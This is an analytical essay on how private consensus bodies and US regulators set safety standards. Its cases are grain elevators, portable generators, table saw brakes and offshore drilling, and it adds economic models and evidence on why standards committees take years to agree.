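Cheit wanted to know whether private bodies or government agencies wrote better safety standards. He chose four hazards that both had tried to control more or less independently, and carried out 72 detailed interviews in 1984 and 1985. He excluded trade associations and favoured private bodies with good reputations, so his cases are better evidence of what private standards can achieve than of how good they usually are.

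There was too little data to compare costs and benefits fully, so Cheit used a lenient test. He judged a standard reasonable if there was credible evidence that its benefits were more than trivial and its costs did not greatly exceed them.

| Hazard | Private standard | Federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Grain elevators | NFPA: too lax | OSHA: reasonable |
| Fires in aircraft | NFPA: too strict | Federal Aviation Administration: too strict |
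| Wood stoves | UL: reasonable | CPSC: too strict |
| Gas space heaters | American Gas Association and ANSI: reasonable | CPSC: reasonable |

Dust can explode inside grain elevators, the buildings where grain is stored and moved. A small blast shakes loose the dust on floors and rafters, which then fuels a much larger one. From 1976 to 1987, 273 explosions killed 146 people in the United States. NFPA began work on a standard after several big explosions around 1920, more than 50 years before OSHA considered writing one. Its rules for electrical equipment were strict, sometimes stricter than the risk justified. But the standard required only that layered dust be removed "concurrently with operations", partly because the industry feared that injured workers would use a definite limit against it in court.

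OSHA took ten years to write its own rule after explosions killed 59 people in December 1977. The rule required action once dust in the most dangerous areas was an eighth of an inch deep. At least one large grain company already used that figure, so NFPA's committee had a workable number available. An appeals court upheld most of OSHA's rule but told the agency to reconsider whether the industry could afford the dust limit.

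The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) moved much faster after a fire on an Air Canada flight killed 23 people in 1983. The agency took less than ten months to turn its proposal into a rule requiring smoke detectors in lavatories and more fire extinguishers. UL warned that household detectors might be unreliable in an aircraft, but the FAA allowed them. The staff who drafted the rule did not know that NFPA had a standard for aircraft extinguishers until NFPA suggested using it.

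NFPA's committee understood the equipment better than the FAA did. It recognised that flexible hoses would help crews reach hidden fires, although it recommended them rather than requiring them. It also required more extinguishers than the FAA did. Cheit considered both standards too strict because fatal cabin fires were so rare that neither was likely to be worth its cost.

UL certified a safe distance between wood stoves and nearby walls by measuring how hot the walls became. Its engineers guessed at some of the limits, but Cheit found wide support for the standard. UL did not test for creosote, a flammable tar that builds up in chimneys and was involved in about 60% of stove fires, because it regarded cleaning the chimney as the owner's job. The CPSC did not address creosote production either. It issued a labelling rule that mostly repeated UL's requirements, and at most about 70% of stoves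 complied with it, compared with about 80% for UL's voluntary standard.

The share of new stoves certified to UL's standard rose from about 10% in 1978 to 80% in 1980. By the CPSC's estimates, injuries did not fall as certification spread. This does not show that the standard failed, since most recorded injuries were burns from touching a hot stove, and many uncertified stoves remained in use. Still, even rapid uptake of a standard may not produce a visible gain in safety.

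Gas space heaters without a chimney can poison people with carbon monoxide in poorly ventilated rooms. The private standards committee had improved the heaters' shielding and ignition, which helped raise the price from about $50 to $180. But it did not require an inexpensive sensor that shuts off the heater when oxygen runs low, though European firms had sold the sensor since 1961. American makers worried that they would be sued if the sensor failed, whereas they could blame the user if a heater without one poisoned someone.

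The CPSC first planned to ban the heaters, then made the sensor mandatory. It took the shut-off level, 18% oxygen, from the private committee's optional requirement. The sensor became standard equipment, and the CPSC later revoked its rule because the private standard by then required the sensor. Cheit thought this was probably the best of the federal rules. Most of the technical content came from private engineers, with the agency supplying the pressure to use it.

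Cheit concluded that neither sector was clearly better. Agencies were more likely to be too strict and private bodies too lax, though one of NFPA's two standards was too strict and the other too lax. Private bodies had more technical know-how, and they tended to start earlier and revise their standards over time. Agencies usually intervened after a disaster and wrote a rule once. But agencies were better at collecting information about accidents and sponsoring research, and more willing to require new technology. Four pairs are too few to show how often either sector succeeds, but they do show that private standards are not always weak.

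### Conditions behind the successes

The boiler code and the better electrical and appliance standards had several advantages in common:

- Engineers had many failures to learn from. Boilers exploded more than 170 times a year in the 1880s, while the FAA had to guess how often a catastrophic cabin fire would occur.
- They could express the hazard as a physical quantity, such as the stress in a steel wall or the temperature of the wall behind a stove, and two competent inspectors would get similar results.
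- The basic technology changed slowly enough for experience to remain useful. ASME took more than 80 years to reduce its divisor from five to 3.5.
- Somebody other than the maker checked the product. Insurers often paid for this work or demanded it, because they lost money when products failed.
- Makers had trouble selling products that did not comply. State laws required the boiler code, and gas companies generally refused to connect uncertified appliances.

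These conditions make competence more likely, but they do not guarantee that a committee will use it. NFPA's committee declined to set a limit on dust in grain elevators, even though the elevators exploded about 23 times a year, anyone could measure the dust with a ruler, and insurers were the largest group on the committee.

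## How strict consensus standards are when safety costs money

NFPA's grain elevator standard failed on strictness, which is the share of avoidable risk that a standard removes when people follow it. A standard can also fail on uptake, the share of products or firms that follow it. If compliant products are otherwise typical, the share of harm a standard prevents is roughly its strictness multiplied by its uptake. For example, a standard that would prevent 90% of injuries if every product complied prevents only 18% if one in five does.

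For batteries in electric scooters and similar vehicles, the main problem is low compliance with the voluntary standards. CPSC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* accepts that many of the standards' provisions are adequate but finds that the products on sale do not substantially comply. It links 39 deaths and 181 injuries from 2019 to 2023 to fires and other battery failures that a mandatory rule might have prevented. For portable generators and table saws, manufacturers and regulators have also disagreed about how strict the standards should be.

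### Portable generators and carbon monoxide

A portable generator gives off carbon monoxide (CO), a poisonous gas with no smell, at hundreds of times the rate of a petrol car. During power cuts some people run generators in garages or basements, and the gas spreads through the house. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Portable Generators* (2023) reports at least 1,332 deaths from generator CO in the United States from 2004 to 2021. The average was 74 a year overall and 85 a year from 2017 to 2019. CPSC (2022) attributes 43% of all CO deaths from consumer products since 2008 to generators.

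UL convened a committee on generators in 2002. The standard it issued in 2009 covered rain and electric shock but not exhaust, although the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had records of at least 542 carbon monoxide deaths from 1999 to 2009. CPSC staff, who sit on the committee without a vote, pressed for limits on emissions. In November 2016 the CPSC proposed its own rule, which would have cut emissions by about 75% for the smallest generators and 90% for the largest.

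The private bodies then moved quickly. UL published CO requirements in January 2018, in the second edition of its standard UL 2201. The Portable Generator Manufacturers' Association (PGMA) published different requirements in April 2018, in its own standard, G300. ANSI approved both. The two committees had met the same procedural requirements but set different levels of protection against the same hazard.

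| | UL 2201 | PGMA G300 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on CO emissions | 150 grams an hour | None |
| Shut-off level, ten-minute average | 150 parts per million | 400 parts per million |
| Shut-off level, single reading | 400 parts per million | 800 parts per million |
| Deaths remaining out of 511 simulated | 0.04 | 68.5 |
| Share of deaths averted | 99.99% | 86.6% |
| Survivors needing hospital care | 3 | 54 |
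| Survivors treated and released | 24 | 88 |

The lower half of the table comes from simulations by CPSC staff and NIST. They took 511 deaths that occurred in or around houses between 2004 and 2012 and modelled how the gas would have moved through the buildings. They ran about 140,000 simulations, using 37 model houses, three detached garages, 28 sets of weather conditions, and various generator sizes and positions. They then repeated the simulations with generators that met each standard.

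G300 prevents fewer deaths partly because shutting off the engine does not remove the carbon monoxide (CO) already in the house, whereas a low-emission engine produces less of it to begin with. People keep breathing the CO after the engine stops. In the vast majority of NIST's tests in a real house, the predicted CO level in occupants' blood peaked hours after the generator had shut off.

The 87% figure may also overstate G300's effectiveness. A generator outside can send exhaust through a window while the air around its sensor stays fairly clean. Such cases made up 6% of the 1,332 recorded deaths but only 2% of those in the simulations. The simulations also assume that the shut-off works. In April 2022 CPSC staff wrote a letter about a fatal incident involving a generator certified to G300. *Consumer Reports Just Found A Major Safety Issue With This Inverter Generator* (O'Neill, 2026) describes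 a model sold with a CO shut-off that failed in Consumer Reports' tests. These cases are too few to estimate a failure rate.

PGMA has argued that people die mainly because they run generators in enclosed spaces, and that a shut-off addresses this mistake directly. A low-emission engine without a shut-off could still fill a closed room with a lethal amount of carbon monoxide, and its owner might wrongly think it safe to use indoors. This was a good objection to the CPSC's 2016 proposal, which limited emissions without requiring a shut-off. The agency added a shut-off requirement in its revised 2023 proposal and acknowledged that the combination would probably save more people. The objection does not apply to UL 2201, which requires both.

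The two sides also gave different figures for uptake. PGMA told the agency that more than 68% of the generators its members shipped met the G300 shut-off requirement by the end of 2022. CPSC staff estimated that 30% of the whole market met it in 2022, and that 5% also met UL's emission limit. Both shut-off figures could be right, because 68% of PGMA members' sales would be 30% of the total if they sold about 44% of all generators and nobody else complied.

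Combining the staff's estimates gives a rough idea of the protection buyers were getting. If 25% of generators in use had only the G300 shut-off, and another 5% also had low emissions and prevented every death they would otherwise have caused, together they would avert about 27% of deaths. The generators with only the shut-off would account for about 22 percentage points of this, and the low-emission ones for five. The weaker standard would be saving more people than the stricter one because more manufacturers follow it.

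Cost helps explain the difference in uptake, since a low-emission engine requires more redesign than a sensor and a switch. The CPSC estimated the benefits of its 2023 proposal at about $273 per generator, or slightly more than $7 for each dollar of direct cost, which implies a direct cost of about $39 per generator. Although that is small relative to the benefits, a manufacturer competing on price may not want to add it before its rivals do.

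The federal rule remains unfinished. The CPSC's agenda, which the agency describes as accurate in November 2025, lists the rule at the final stage and says staff are considering whether to adopt the UL and PGMA standards. Staff planned to send the commissioners a notice in May 2026 that would release the supporting data. According to Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Operating Plan, White House Re-Submits Commission Nominee* (2026), generators were one of only three subjects on which the agency planned new product standards that year. But the CPSC's *Federal Register Notices* has no entry on generators between 20 April and 6 August 2026.

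One option on the agenda is to let manufacturers comply with either UL 2201 or a 2023 edition of G300. This would largely solve the uptake problem, but manufacturers could choose the cheaper standard. If the 2023 edition is about as protective as the one in the simulations, and every generator in use complied with it, about 11 of the 85 yearly deaths would still occur.

### Table saws

The user of a table saw pushes wood into a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat surface. In 2017 these blades sent an estimated 26,500 people to American emergency departments, about 2,800 of them with amputations. These figures come from a special survey reported in CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023).

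SawStop has sold a table saw with a flesh-sensing brake since 2004. The saw puts a weak electrical signal on the blade. Skin conducts electricity much better than dry wood, so a touch changes the signal. A spring then drives an aluminium block into the teeth, and the blade stops within a few thousandths of a second and drops below the table. The user usually gets a small cut, but has to replace the brake cartridge and often the blade.

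SawStop's founders petitioned the CPSC in April 2003 to require protection of this kind. UL's standard for table saws, UL 987, instead required, from January 2010, a guard made of separate parts that users could remove and refit more easily. The guard had to be attached to a riving knife, a curved plate behind the blade that keeps the wood from pinching the blade and being thrown back at the user.

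| Year | Emergency department visits | Visits per 10,000 saws in use |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 30,100 | 34.7 |
| 2015 | 30,800 | 37.2 |
| 2020 | 34,600 | 39.1 |
| 2021 | 30,000 | 29.9 |

The agency found no statistically significant trend from 2010 to 2021 in injuries, amputations, hospital admissions, or injuries per saw. An earlier analysis of data starting in 2004, six years before the new guard, also found no change.

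The new guard may still have helped despite these numbers. Any single year's estimate could be wrong by about 20% either way, enough to hide a modest improvement. Many older saws were also still in use, since cabinet saws, the heaviest type, last more than 20 years on average. The survey of 2017 injuries suggested that saws with the new guard might be somewhat safer than older ones.

But a guard protects only people who leave it on, and users take it off to see the cut better or to make cuts it obstructs. The Power Tool Institute (PTI), the manufacturers' trade association, analysed 299 accidents from 2007 to 2015. In 35% of them the saw had been fitted with the new type of guard, and more than half of those users had removed it before the accident.

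UL itself came to favour the brake. In 2015 and 2016 it held ballots on proposals that would have allowed a saw to cut no more than 4 mm into an artificial finger moving towards the blade at one metre per second. UL's research had identified 4 mm as the depth at which a simple cut becomes one needing serious medical attention. CPSC staff supported both proposals, but both failed. UL could only publish the test as a voluntary recommended practice for manufacturers.

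The industry made several arguments against a compulsory brake. Manufacturers said it would add hundreds of dollars to the price of a saw. Bench saws, the small portable type, make up 79% of sales and can cost as little as $129. Some buyers might keep an old saw or make the same cuts with a more dangerous tool. Wet wood can also set off the brake, and the user then has to buy a new cartridge. Manufacturers added that the guard works when people use it, and that anyone who wants a brake can already buy one.

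They also objected that SawStop was asking the government to make its competitors buy its patented invention, and Bosch's experience gave them strong evidence. Bosch developed its own system, which limited cuts to between 1.8 and 2.5 mm in CPSC tests, about as well as SawStop's. SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which found that Bosch had infringed two patents and in January 2017 barred it from importing and selling the saws. A rule issued that year might have forced other manufacturers to accept a licence on SawStop's terms or leave the market.

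The CPSC nevertheless proposed a rule in May 2017. It set a maximum cut depth of 3.5 mm, half a millimetre below UL's limit to allow for the outer layer of skin, and did not specify how saws should meet it. When the agency revised the proposal in November 2023, it expected the rule to prevent or reduce about 49,000 injuries a year, including those treated outside emergency departments, with net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion.

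By 2023 some of the objections were weaker. Two SawStop patents had expired, and an Austrian company, Felder, was selling a system that detects a hand before it reaches the blade, though only on its most expensive saw. SawStop's 68-pound portable saw met the proposed limit. CPSC staff fitted a brake to a 33-pound battery-powered saw, and it stopped the blade without damaging the saw. The agency heard oral comments on 28 February 2024, and SawStop offered to give the public an important patent if the rule took effect. Manufacturers doubted that one patent would be enough, because SawStop held many others.

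In August 2025 the CPSC abandoned its table saw proposal along with several others. In its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025), the agency objected to rules that impose unnecessary costs, restrict choice, reduce competition or favour foreign companies. It later said it had prevented a foreign patent holder from gaining a monopoly on table saws; a German group had bought SawStop after the 2017 proposal. Consumer advocates cited in ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles* warned that the withdrawals would lead to more amputations.

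The patent argument justified caution about licensing, especially in 2017, but it is a weaker reason to leave the brake out of a private standard altogether. ANSI lets a standard require patented technology if the owner agrees to license it on reasonable terms, so UL's committee could have made the requirement depend on such an agreement.

### Offshore drilling

On 20 April 2010, an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and the government estimated that nearly five million barrels of oil escaped. President Obama appointed a national commission, which published its report, *Deep Water*, in January 2011.

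Federal regulators had written at least 78 standards from the American Petroleum Institute (API) into their offshore rules. API was also the oil industry's main lobbyist in Washington. The commission concluded that API's lobbying compromised its role in setting standards, because it regularly resisted rules that regulators thought would make drilling safer but that would also raise costs. One industry representative told the commission that API's safety standards were increasingly the "lowest common denominator", meaning a level that almost every operator could easily reach. The commission reasoned that weaknesses in these standards had also undermined federal regulation, because the government based its own rules on them.

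On the day of the blowout, the Deepwater Horizon's crew misread a negative-pressure test. In this test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well to see whether the cement at the bottom holds back the oil and gas. If the pressure builds up again, the well is probably leaking. The commission found that neither federal rules nor industry standards required the test or explained how to carry it out and interpret it.

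API also helped keep one of its better standards voluntary. In 1991 the regulator considered requiring companies to adopt formal safety management systems. API offered to write a recommended practice instead, and published it in 1993. In 2009 the regulator proposed making parts of such a system compulsory, and the industry objected. The government made API's whole document binding in October 2010, six months after the blowout.

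API rejected the commission's finding that the industry had a systemic safety problem. It also defended its ANSI-accredited standards work. Regulators, academics and contractors could join its committees, and API said it kept the staff who ran them apart from its lobbyists. This separation may protect the staff from pressure, but the same companies pay for the lobbying and employ many of the engineers who vote on standards. However, the commission did not systematically compare API's standards with best practice, and it relied partly on what industry officials told it.

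The commission wanted the industry to create a safety institute independent of API, like the one American nuclear operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident. The industry created a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but put it inside API. The government separated safety regulation from the agency that leased offshore land and collected royalties, and made negative-pressure tests compulsory. In 2012 API replaced its recommended practice on blowout preventers, the valves that seal a well in an emergency, with a standard containing firm requirements. Regulators made that standard binding in 2016 and added requirements of their own. They relaxed some of these requirements in 2019 and tightened the rules again in 2023.

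### How voting favours a mild rule

ANSI limits the share of seats any interest group can hold on a safety committee, so companies that would pay for a stricter rule seldom have a majority, but they may be able to block the rule without one. Suppose a committee has 21 members, seven of them manufacturers, and approval takes 14 votes. If one parts supplier or retailer joins the manufacturers in voting against a rule, the rule gets at most 13 votes and fails.

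Manufacturers also differ in how much a strict rule would cost them. Suppose nine firms vote on a rule that would add $10 to the first firm's cost per unit, $20 to the second's, and so on up to $90, and each firm will accept up to $50. Five firms vote yes, enough for a simple majority. To get a sixth vote and reach two-thirds, the drafters have to weaken the rule until it costs every firm a sixth less. To satisfy all nine, they have to cut each firm's cost by 44%. Consensus procedures push drafters toward satisfying every firm, because the committee must try to resolve objections even when it already has enough votes.

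The people a strict rule would protect have less influence. Nobody knows that a generator will poison them next winter, so few future victims have a reason to follow a committee's work, let alone pay someone to attend. Insurers filled this gap for boilers. When a table saw cuts off a finger, much of the cost falls on the victim and on health insurers, who have had no comparable part in writing saw standards.

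Fear of lawsuits can also make manufacturers resist stricter standards, as it did with grain dust and gas heaters. If a company concedes that saws need a brake, people injured by its older saws may use that against it in court.

A firm that already sells a safer product may want a strict standard, as SawStop did, but its competitors can present the proposal as an attempt to capture the market. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected SawStop's antitrust claim that rivals had conspired to keep the brake out of UL's standard, because the standard did not stop SawStop from selling its saws.

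The ballots on the saw brake also complicate the earlier evidence of UL's competence, which came mainly from standards its own engineers wrote. In 2015 and 2016 UL's engineers had a measurable limit, a workable test and a product that passed, but a committee of outside interests made the decision. Balanced voting keeps a laboratory from imposing its view on an industry, but in this case it probably produced a weaker standard than UL would have written alone.

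The threat of a government rule can change how firms vote on a proposed standard, because the alternative may be a rule they like even less. UL's generator committee had existed for more than 14 years when the CPSC proposed its generator rule in 2016. Within 17 months of that proposal, UL and PGMA both had carbon monoxide requirements, so the long delay was evidently not due to the time needed to write them. The threat does not always work. The CPSC proposed requiring a brake on saws in 2017 and again in 2023, but UL's standard still did not require one when the agency gave up.

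### Disputed standards and unfinished rules

None of these cases is typical. The CPSC can override an established voluntary standard only if the standard is inadequate or poorly followed, so the agency's rulemaking files contain mostly bad examples. Presidents appoint commissions after disasters. When a committee adopts a strict rule and most manufacturers already comply, nobody has a reason to do a study like the one with 140,000 simulations. Cheit's comparison is biased the other way, toward reputable private bodies, yet even those tended to be too lax.

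The cases therefore show how a standard can end up too weak, but not how often this happens. A better estimate would require comparing each standard in a random sample of safety standards to the best protection available at a reasonable cost. The generator simulations are a good model for this because they tested two standards against the same deaths, but repeating them for hundreds of products would be expensive.

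Government rulemaking was also slow. The CPSC took eight years after SawStop's petition to issue its first formal notice on table saws, another six to propose a rule, and six more to revise it. From 2010 to 2021, emergency departments treated about 367,000 injuries from saw blades. The CPSC has been working on its generator rule since 2006.

Some of this delay comes from the findings on costs, benefits and voluntary standards that Congress requires, and some is political. Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory “Turning Point”* recounts that President Trump removed the agency's three Democratic commissioners in May 2025, three months before the CPSC announced the withdrawals. Federal Register (2025) records the formal end of the saw rule on 29 September 2025, more than 22 years after the petition. To require a brake, the CPSC would have to start with a new proposal.

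## Why consensus takes years

Private standards bodies are slow too, although 22 years would be unusual. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) cites a 1991 IEC report that put the average time to develop a standard at 87 months, more than seven years. By 1999, according to the IEC, a fifth of its standards took less than three years. An older ISO planning chart gave committees three years by default and two on an accelerated track.

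Committees spend this time on fixed procedure, technical work and bargaining. Procedure is the easiest part to measure. Besides the 38 weeks of voting and comment, ISO/IEC rules allow 16 weeks to submit the enquiry draft once the committee agrees on it, 16 to prepare the final text after the vote, 12 to distribute that text and six to publish the standard. If each step takes the full time allowed, procedure takes about 20 months.

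The technical work is to find a limit that reduces the harm and a test that different laboratories can repeat. Before UL could propose a 4 mm limit on cut depth for table saws, for example, its researchers had to establish how deep a cut must be to be serious, and different voting rules would not have made that research faster.

Members are bargaining when they know enough to choose an option but still argue over which one. Bargaining is hard to observe because a company that is stalling will usually raise technical objections. Economists have therefore used models to predict how long it should last, and have tested them against unusually detailed records from one standards body.

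### Waiting for the other side to give up

Suppose two companies each want a committee to adopt their own design. Both would prefer either design to no standard, but each would earn more if its own design won. The winner gets W and the loser gets a smaller but still positive amount, L. The companies can't merge the designs or pay each other to give in, so the committee is stuck until one concedes. Economists call this a war of attrition. Both companies discount the future at a rate r, so if r is 10% a year, income that arrives a year late is worth about 10% less.

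Neither company can plan to concede on a predictable date. If one expected its rival to concede in June, it would wait until then, and the rival would do better to concede at once. When both follow the same strategy, each instead has a constant chance per year, h, of conceding.

To find h, consider a company deciding whether to hold out for a short extra time, dt. Holding out delays the loser's payoff, which costs the company rL × dt. There is a probability of h × dt that the rival concedes in that time, in which case the company gains W − L. The company is willing either to wait or to concede only if the cost and the expected gain are equal:

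rL = h(W − L), so h = rL/(W − L)

Either company can end the deadlock, so it ends at a rate of 2h, and the expected delay is 1/(2h):

expected delay = (W − L)/(2rL)

The table uses W = 10 and r = 10% a year.

| Loser's payoff (L) | Chance of conceding, per company per year (h) | Expected delay | Expected payoff from holding out | Expected payoff from an immediate coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
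| 8 | 0.40 | 1.25 years | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 5 years | 5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 45 years | 1 | 5.5 |

Higher stakes lead to longer delays because a company with a lot to gain from winning will keep waiting even if its rival is unlikely to give up soon. Both companies are in this position, so both rarely concede. The delay depends on the gap between the winner's payoff and the loser's payoff, relative to the loser's payoff, so doubling both payoffs doesn't change it.

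On average, each company earns no more by holding out than by conceding on the first day, because the cost of waiting cancels the advantage of winning. Both would do better to pick the winner by coin toss at the start. Greater impatience doesn't help them, because if r doubles to 20%, the delay halves but each year of it costs twice as much.

In 1988, the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner used a model of this kind to compare committees with a race in the market, where each company launches its own design and hopes that buyers will follow. In that model, the committee is slower but more likely to end with everyone using the same standard (Farrell and Simcoe, *Four Paths to Compatibility*, 2011).

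### When delay picks the better design

A coin toss ignores quality, so Farrell and Simcoe changed the model so that each company privately knows how good its own design is, and both companies earn more from a better standard. A company with a good design gains more if its rival concedes, so it holds out longer. If both companies follow the same strategy, the better design always wins. But the wait is longest when both designs are good, which is often when the choice between them matters least.

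A neutral party can improve on this even without knowing which design is better. It waits long enough for companies with weak designs to drop out, then picks one of the two remaining designs at random. If it times this correctly, companies with weak designs concede just as early as before, because they would rather accept the rival's design, which is probably much better, than win with their own.

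The next table applies Farrell and Simcoe's formulas to designs whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, again with W = 10 and r = 10%. Each figure is the average quality of the adopted design, discounted for the delay.

| How the committee decides | L = 8 | L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss at once | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Companies hold out until one concedes | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Neutral party breaks any remaining deadlock | 0.63 (after 1.5 years) | 0.57 (after 1.2 years) |
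| Better design at once (the ideal) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Holding out works fairly well when the stakes are low, and the neutral party adds almost nothing. It is barely better than choosing at random when the stakes are high, though the neutral party then recovers some of the loss.

The neutral party could be a committee member with no product at stake, a large customer, or a government agency that must decide by a deadline but will accept the industry's standard if it arrives in time. The CPSC had a similar effect on generator standards when it proposed its own rule in 2016. A standards body can also reduce the stakes directly, for example by limiting what the winner may charge for its patents.

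These results assume that companies hold out only because their designs are good. In practice, small firms are often more eager than large ones to get a standard, so a large firm may win just because it can wait longer.

### Bargaining while the technology improves

Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, models a committee whose designs can get better while it argues. In each round, the members spend resources to take part and try to improve their designs. The company with the best design then proposes it, and may offer the others concessions such as a technical compromise or a cheaper patent licence. If everyone accepts, the design becomes the standard. Otherwise the committee begins another round.

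Some of this delay is efficient. Suppose the best design so far is worth 100 to the members as a group, and another year of work has an even chance of raising its value to 130. The expected gain is 15. Waiting would cost the members 3 in meetings and, at a 10% discount rate, another 10 because the benefits arrive a year later. The gain exceeds the total cost of 13, so they should wait. Once they have a design worth 130, the best ideas may already be in it. If a further year offers only a one-in-five chance of gaining another 30, the expected gain is 6 and the cost is 16 (3 in meetings and 13 from the delay), so they should stop.

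The members will stop at the right time if none of them cares whose design wins, or if the winner can fully compensate the losers. Otherwise they will wait too long. A company whose design has fallen behind may reject the one worth 130, because another year might put its own design in front. The leader could offer concessions in return for its consent, but a concession often takes more from the leader than it gives the other company.

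Even an excessive delay may produce a better standard, because committee members spend longer searching for one. But they may also make the design worse by adding features to satisfy everyone.

### Evidence from Internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols that computers use to exchange data over the Internet. *Delay and de jure standardization* (Simcoe, 2006) reports that 21 people attended its first meeting in 1986, and that by 2001 its meetings regularly drew more than 2,000. Most of the early members worked for universities or governments. The share from private companies rose from about 50% in 1993 to more than 80% in 2001. These companies had products that a standard could help or hurt. Microsoft and AOL, for example, submitted competing proposals for instant messaging.

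An IETF working group needs only "rough consensus", which is judged by its chair and requires the support of well over half the active members. Even so, according to a 2004 IETF document, the organisation had no effective way to stop an individual from blocking progress without also shutting out people who had a good reason to reopen a decision.

The IETF took longer to develop standards as it grew. Proposals first submitted in 1993 took an average of 490 days to go from first draft to last revision, while those first submitted in 2001 took 1,002 days. Bargaining may explain the slowdown, but so may more complicated protocols and busier reviewers.

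To separate these causes, Simcoe used documents that the IETF publishes without endorsing, such as experimental ideas and advice on applying a standard. They go through the same review as standards, often in the same working group, but nobody has to follow them, so companies have little reason to hold them up. If complexity or overworked reviewers had caused the whole slowdown, the unendorsed documents should have slowed just as much.

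He measured commercial interest by the share of company addresses on each working group's mailing list, which he called the "suit-to-beard ratio". His main comparison covered 773 standards and 393 unendorsed documents. Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to an unendorsed document. Participation rose by about 30 points between 1993 and 2003, which implies that commercialisation added nearly eight months to a typical standard, or about 30% of the average 774 days.

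The estimate depends on the method. When Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group, the effect fell to 5.4 days per point. It rose to 12.3 days when he allowed for the possibility that authors had relabelled some disputed standards as unendorsed documents. Over 30 points, these estimates imply an extra delay of five to 12 months. The effect also varied by subject, from roughly zero to 11.7 days per point. It was strongest for protocols close to the applications people use, where companies were introducing most of their new products.

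Standards with academic or non-profit authors took three to six months longer. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to offer in a negotiation. A large company can license its patents to a rival, or give way in one committee in return for support in another, but a professor usually can't. This evidence is weaker, because the difference was not statistically significant within working groups.

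The study is observational, and a commercially important protocol may take longer because it needs more technical care than the advice published alongside it. It also does not show that the extra time was wasted. In earlier drafts of the paper, Simcoe found that later documents cited the slower standards more often. The additional debate may have improved those standards, or important standards may attract more debate.

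### Why safety standards differ

Internet protocols are compatibility standards, which let products work together. Companies mostly follow these without being forced to, because a device that doesn't comply can't connect to anything. But a company that ignores the generator standard can still sell a generator that works, probably at a lower price. So even after a committee agrees on a safety standard, governments, insurers or customers have to make companies follow it.

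A company has less reason to hold up a standard that it can ignore, so the longest disputes are probably over safety standards that regulators or large buyers are likely to require. A committee can save time by outvoting objectors, but if they don't have to comply, it may lose some of the adoption that consensus was meant to secure.

In the war-of-attrition model, both companies prefer either design to having no standard, but a manufacturer may prefer to have no safety rule. As the conceding company's gain from the standard (L) approaches zero, the expected delay grows without limit, and a company that would lose money under any new rule has no reason to concede. This would help explain why UL's generator committee took so long to act on carbon monoxide.

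Deadlines are less useful in this situation. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, somebody chooses a design when time runs out, whereas ISO and IEC cancel the project. If every member wants a standard, the threat of cancellation may push them to agree, although they could also start again with a new project. But a member that wants no standard only has to keep the argument going. In ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a long-time member of an ISO/IEC information security committee expects the stricter limits to give national bodies more opportunity to delay a project deliberately, by steering it into contentious or irrelevant issues. He also thinks some standards will be less mature when published.

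Delays in safety standards also harm different people than delays in protocols do. Companies arguing over a protocol lose sales until they agree, which gives them a reason to settle. When a committee argues over generator exhaust, most of the harm falls on the people who are poisoned in the meantime.

On the other hand, safety committees can often compromise more easily. A committee split between shutting off a generator at 150 and at 400 parts per million of carbon monoxide could settle on 275, whereas two incompatible message formats have no midpoint. The committee may agree quickly, and the compromise may cost manufacturers nothing, but users would be less protected than at 150. Simcoe's 7.8 days per point therefore can't serve as an estimate for safety standards, and it is unclear whether the figure is too high or too low for them.

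### Faster routes

Standards bodies have several ways to avoid a long deadlock. Farrell and Simcoe describe committees that start before companies have committed to particular designs. But companies contribute little when they don't yet see a market, so universities and government laboratories have to do more of the work. A committee can also publish a partial standard that leaves out the disputed points. In a safety standard, the disputed point may be the main hazard, such as a generator's exhaust.

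Other routes are faster. ASME publishes a new edition of its boiler code every two years, and between editions it can issue a code case, which lets manufacturers use a material, design or inspection method that the code doesn't yet cover. Where the code is law, the authorities may have to accept each case separately. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, publishes lists of the code cases it accepts, sometimes with extra conditions. Code cases can permit new practices quickly, but because they are normally optional, they are poorly suited to imposing a stricter rule on everyone.

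NFPA can change a code between editions through a tentative interim amendment. The public can comment, and the technical committee votes on both the amendment's technical merit and whether the matter is an emergency. Three-quarters of the committee must vote yes on each question, compared with two-thirds for an ordinary revision. NFPA's Standards Council then decides whether to issue the amendment.

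An amendment can take a few months. In the last week of January 2026, HFM Magazine's *NFPA weekly update* listed a proposed amendment on storing flammable liquids as open for comment. Comments closed on 5 March and the ballot passed on 9 March, as HFM Magazine later reported. The Council still had to approve the amendment. Little time remains once the Council acts. An amendment to the code on boiler hazards took effect 20 days after NFPA issued it, according to HFM Magazine.

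NFPA issues emergency amendments without a full round of drafting and review, so the technical committee must reconsider each one when it prepares the next edition. These amendments can also deal with routine matters. In August 2023, NFPA issued one to its fire code that mainly updated passages copied from an old edition of another NFPA standard.

ISO and IEC offer several alternatives to a full international standard.

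| Document | Minimum formal steps | Who must approve it | Longest life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Specification | Usually a 12-week vote to start and an eight-week vote to publish | Two-thirds of participating members voting | No limit |
| Publicly Available Specification | A decision to start and an eight-week vote to publish | A simple majority of participating members voting | Six years |
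| International Workshop Agreement | 90 days' notice and at least one workshop | The workshop, by consensus | Six years |

These periods don't include the time needed to write the document. A Technical Specification can contain firm requirements, like a full standard, and ISO and IEC intend it for subjects that are still developing. A committee can also use one to publish a draft that failed to win enough support as an international standard. By choosing a Technical Specification, the committee gives up the 12-week enquiry in which every national body votes. It also gives up uniformity, because ISO and IEC allow competing specifications with different technical solutions, provided that none conflicts with an existing international standard.

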